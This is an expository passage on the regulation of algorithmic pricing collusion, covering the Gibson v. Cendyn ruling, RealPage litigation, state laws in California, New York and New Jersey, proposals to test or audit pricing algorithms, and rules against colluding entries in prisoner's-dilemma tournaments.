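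In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled in a case about hotels that used the same pricing software. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* calls this the first appellate decision on such software, and FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* reproduces the opinion. Guests had sued the operators of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, the software company. Each hotel continuously gave the software its own prices and occupancy, and the software recommended room prices at least once a day. A connected tool collected competitors' public prices. According to the guests, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations.

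The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The trial court dismissed this claim because the guests had not alleged enough facts to suggest an agreement. The guests dropped the claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit did not rule on it, but the facts in its opinion suggest what the claim lacked. The hotels had adopted the software over about a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004, whereas a sudden joint switch would have looked more like a plan. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. The hotels did not have to follow the recommendations, although employees needed permission to override them.

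In their second claim, the guests argued that the hotels' licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices. This claim did not require them to prove a secret agreement. They wanted the court to assess the licences under the rule of reason, which means examining a practice's purpose and effects in its market. (Price-fixing between competitors is illegal "per se", so a court does not need to examine its effects.) The Ninth Circuit refused because the licences did not restrict how the hotels competed with one another. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm hired by several hotels. The hotels would all learn the same things about their customers, but each would have as much reason as before to undercut the others.

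The guests also relied on a 1960 case in which a court upheld the conviction of car dealers who had circulated a price list. The list wasn't binding, but the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that US agencies have similarly argued that a shared algorithm that suggests starting prices can break the law even if competitors end up charging different prices. The Ninth Circuit answered the guests that the car dealers had made an agreement with one another, which the guests no longer claimed the hotels had done.

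The Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' appeal on 20 April 2026 (Law360, *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*). Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that companies face dozens of other price-fixing cases over shared software. Critics think the Ninth Circuit's ruling will allow too much collusion. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices.

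That may overstate the ruling, because the court left two questions open. It said its analysis might change if a vendor shared competitors' confidential information, and it did not decide whether firms may let a third party make binding price decisions for them. A question similar to the second has come up in New Jersey, where the state has sued landlords and RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software. Koenig (2026) reports in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that a federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2026 because all but one of the landlords had allegedly given up much of their control over prices. Investigators can use contracts and software settings to check whether landlords gave up that control, without knowing what the landlords intended.

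### Rules about shared software

RealPage has been central to American attempts to regulate pricing software. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential data and align their rents. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) says that RealPage has since accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Such a settlement shows other vendors what enforcers object to, but not whether a court would have found the conduct illegal.

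Several states have written their own rules. California's law, AB 325, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or private. Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 16729* bans using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing somebody else to adopt the prices it recommends, but it does not ban the methods themselves. The conspiracy ban still requires proof of an agreement. The section does not define coercion, so a vendor that charged customers more whenever they overrode its recommendations might not know whether it was breaking the law.

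AB 325 makes it easier to bring a case. According to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. More claimants should therefore reach the stage where they can demand a firm's internal documents, but more innocent firms will have to pay for a defence. An earlier draft would also have banned algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. Legislators dropped this ban, apparently because they worried about discouraging innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025). The final law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026).

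New York chose a stricter rule for rents. The law, printed in the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting prices or similar data from at least two landlords, processing the data and recommending rents or other terms. Subsection 2 forbids anyone to help landlords agree not to compete, for example by licensing such software. Under subsection 3, a landlord who sets rents based on the software's recommendations has made an unlawful agreement, even without contact with other landlords. The landlord must have acted knowingly or with reckless disregard, which should protect a landlord who had no reason to know how the software worked.

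RealPage challenged the law in November 2025, arguing that it restricted lawful advice. On 29 September 2026, federal judge Valerie Caproni temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing subsection 3. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that, as the court read it, a landlord could break the law by following the advice of a consultant who had used software to analyse public rents. The court thought the rule probably restricted more speech than necessary because it did not distinguish between public and private data.

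The court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and called its decision a "close call", according to *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026). The order leaves subsection 2 in force and does not stop private parties from suing under subsection 3. *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the attorney general asked the court in October to reconsider and that RealPage opposed the request.

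New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, may avoid this problem. It mostly targets software that uses competitors' non-public information. Information counts as non-public unless it is available free of charge, so a paid database of advertised rents could fall under the law.

The table shows how each rule would probably apply to landlords. For New York, it shows subsection 3 as written and assumes the landlords know how the software works.

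| What the landlords do | Sherman Act, following *Gibson* | California's AB 325 | New York, subsection 3 | New Jersey's FAIR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree to follow software that pools private data** | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| **Separately buy software that pools private data** | Left open | Legal unless someone coerces them | Illegal | Illegal |
| **Separately buy software that uses only public data** | Legal | Legal unless someone coerces them | Illegal | Probably legal |
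| **Each use their own software and only public data** | Legal | Legal | Unclear | Probably legal |

The last case is unclear in New York because the definition does not require two landlords to use the same software. A landlord's own program might meet the definition if it collected rent data from two competitors.

A ban on pooling private data will punish some landlords who never meant to collude. The data might even help a landlord discover that a flat is empty because the rent is too high. Hartline and colleagues similarly argue that San Francisco's 2024 ban, which they describe as covering all algorithmic rent-setting, excludes software that would make the market more competitive. A ban on pooling also misses collusion that needs no private data, such as collusion between programs that respond to each other's advertised prices.

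European law reaches somewhat further because it covers concerted practices. But separate learning programs may escape it too, because the Wood Pulp test allows parallel prices that have another plausible explanation. Cho and Williams report that the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have discussed legal changes to deal with algorithmic collusion.

### Prohibiting certain algorithms

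Harrington proposed in 2018 that governments prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties. An authority could then act against two programs that had learned to collude, even if their owners had never met. It would read a program's code or run the program on simulated market data to check for a prohibited property.

Hartline and colleagues distinguish two ways an authority could regulate these programs. It could announce a fixed set of tests and ban every program that failed, which would be a per se rule. Or it could study each program's behaviour in its own market and decide whether that behaviour was competitive, which is closer to the rule of reason. With fixed tests, a firm knows in advance what it has to pass. A case-by-case assessment can take account of unusual markets, but the firm has to guess what the authority will decide.

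A fixed test needs a property that separates collusion from competition, and such a property is hard to find. Suppose the authority tests the two shops' programs by cutting the rival's price to 13 for one day and then returning it to 15. It bans any program that responds with more than one day of low prices. Grim trigger fails, but tit-for-tat passes because it posts 13 only once. Yet two shops playing tit-for-tat can still sustain a price of 15 if each values tomorrow's profit at least a third as much as today's, which is the same threshold as for grim trigger. The authority could instead ban any program that responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, but this would stop shops from matching a competitor's sale, which is a normal part of competition.

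Reading a program's code takes expensive experts and may leak trade secrets. A firm could also design its program to pass tests and then behave differently in the market. Hartline and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which sold cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests.

An authority could instead make sellers prove that their programs are harmless. It would publish a precise specification, and each seller would submit a mathematical proof that its program met it. This is compatible with Rice's theorem because nobody needs a test that works for every possible program. A computer can check the proof, and a seller who can't find one can write a simpler program. The rule would therefore exclude some harmless programs, including many neural networks, and its effectiveness would depend on how well the specification defined harm.

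Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to attach a second program to the seller's own. This "pricing wrapper" would monitor the seller's program and ensure that the combination had low regret. The seller could then keep a program that nobody else understood, though it would no longer fully control its prices.

### Keeping records

A seller could keep the records that Hartline and colleagues' regret audit requires instead of opening its code to an authority. The seller may consider some of these records private, such as the probability of posting each price. Hartline and colleagues suggest that an auditor could estimate these probabilities from the prices posted over a short period if the seller's pricing program learns slowly.

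A bill by US senator Amy Klobuchar would prohibit pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data and would create an audit process for users and distributors, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*.

The main objection to judging firms by such records is that firms may not be able to foresee what their programs will do. The same learning code can produce collusion in one run and not in another. If an authority fined every firm whose prices stayed too high, it would also fine firms like those in Cho and Williams's model, which did not intend to collude and had no collusive plan to abandon.

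Hartline and colleagues answer that firms can use known low-regret algorithms, so they don't have to guess what their rivals' programs will learn. A firm could also calculate its own regret regularly and replace the program if the figure was too high. A firm that ignored a high figure would have a weaker excuse. But such checks are easier for an online retailer with its own data scientists than for a shopkeeper using a vendor's software, and a small seller may not make enough sales for a reliable audit.

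A seller can also pass the audit while charging too much, either by behaving as though its costs were higher than they are, as noted earlier, or by ignoring useful information. The shop in the regret example could earn 56 on a busy day at a price of 14, and 20 on a quiet day at a price of 12. If it ignores what it knows about the two kinds of day and always charges 14, it earns 300 over five busy and five quiet days. Charging 12 every day or 15 every day would earn only 250, so its regret is zero. Yet quiet-day customers pay 14 when the shop would have earned more by charging them 12. Hartline and colleagues accept such cases because an auditor cannot see what the seller knows.

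### Tournament rules

An organiser can permit groups, as Kendall did in 2004. Then nobody has to decide whether two programs are colluding, and the organiser can't disqualify an innocent entrant. This disadvantages independent entrants such as Au and Nau, who lost to the leaders of two groups in the noisy league of 2005.

A limit on entries reduces this advantage. In the earlier example with 200 entrants, each helper that defects against outsiders adds 4 points to its leader's lead over a good outsider. The limit of 20 programs in 2005 allowed 19 helpers, enough for a lead of 76 points. A limit of ten would allow nine helpers and a lead of 36 points. Either limit would stop the weak leader described earlier, which needed 23 helpers to win, but not a group whose leader is already as good as the best outsiders.

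The 2005 limit applied to institutions, so it could also exclude people who had not worked together. If 21 students at the same university had each written a program alone, the organisers would have had to turn one away.

Even a single hidden helper matters under the seemingly safer rule of one entry per person. Again counting one round from every match, in a league of 50 where each program also plays a copy of itself, good programs that cooperate with one another each earn 3 × 50 = 150 points. A leader with one helper earns 3 × 49 + 5 = 152, even if the helper cooperates with everyone else. This 1.3 per cent lead is slightly larger than APavlov's winning margin in the single-entry league of 2005.

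All these limits work only if the organisers know who the entrants are. Under a limit of 20, inventing an entrant, as Slany and Kienreich did with the student Constantin Ionescu, lets someone submit another 20 programs. Under a one-entry rule, it lets them submit a second program to help the first. Asking for proof of identity would probably have exposed the invented student, but it would not reveal an agreement between two real people to help each other.

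An organiser might try to discourage teams from using helpers by giving the prize to the team with the best average score. The empire at war in the earlier example would then do badly, averaging only 258 points. But if its helpers entered under another name, the leader would count as a team of one and average 640, so the rule would make false names even more valuable.

An organiser who can't verify names could instead score each entry only against programs the organiser has chosen. Helpers would then be useless, because they would never play their leader. The organiser might keep the opponents unpredictable by drawing them at random from a fixed set, as in Li's small competitions. But the contest would no longer show how the entrants' programs perform against one another, which is much of the reason for holding a tournament.
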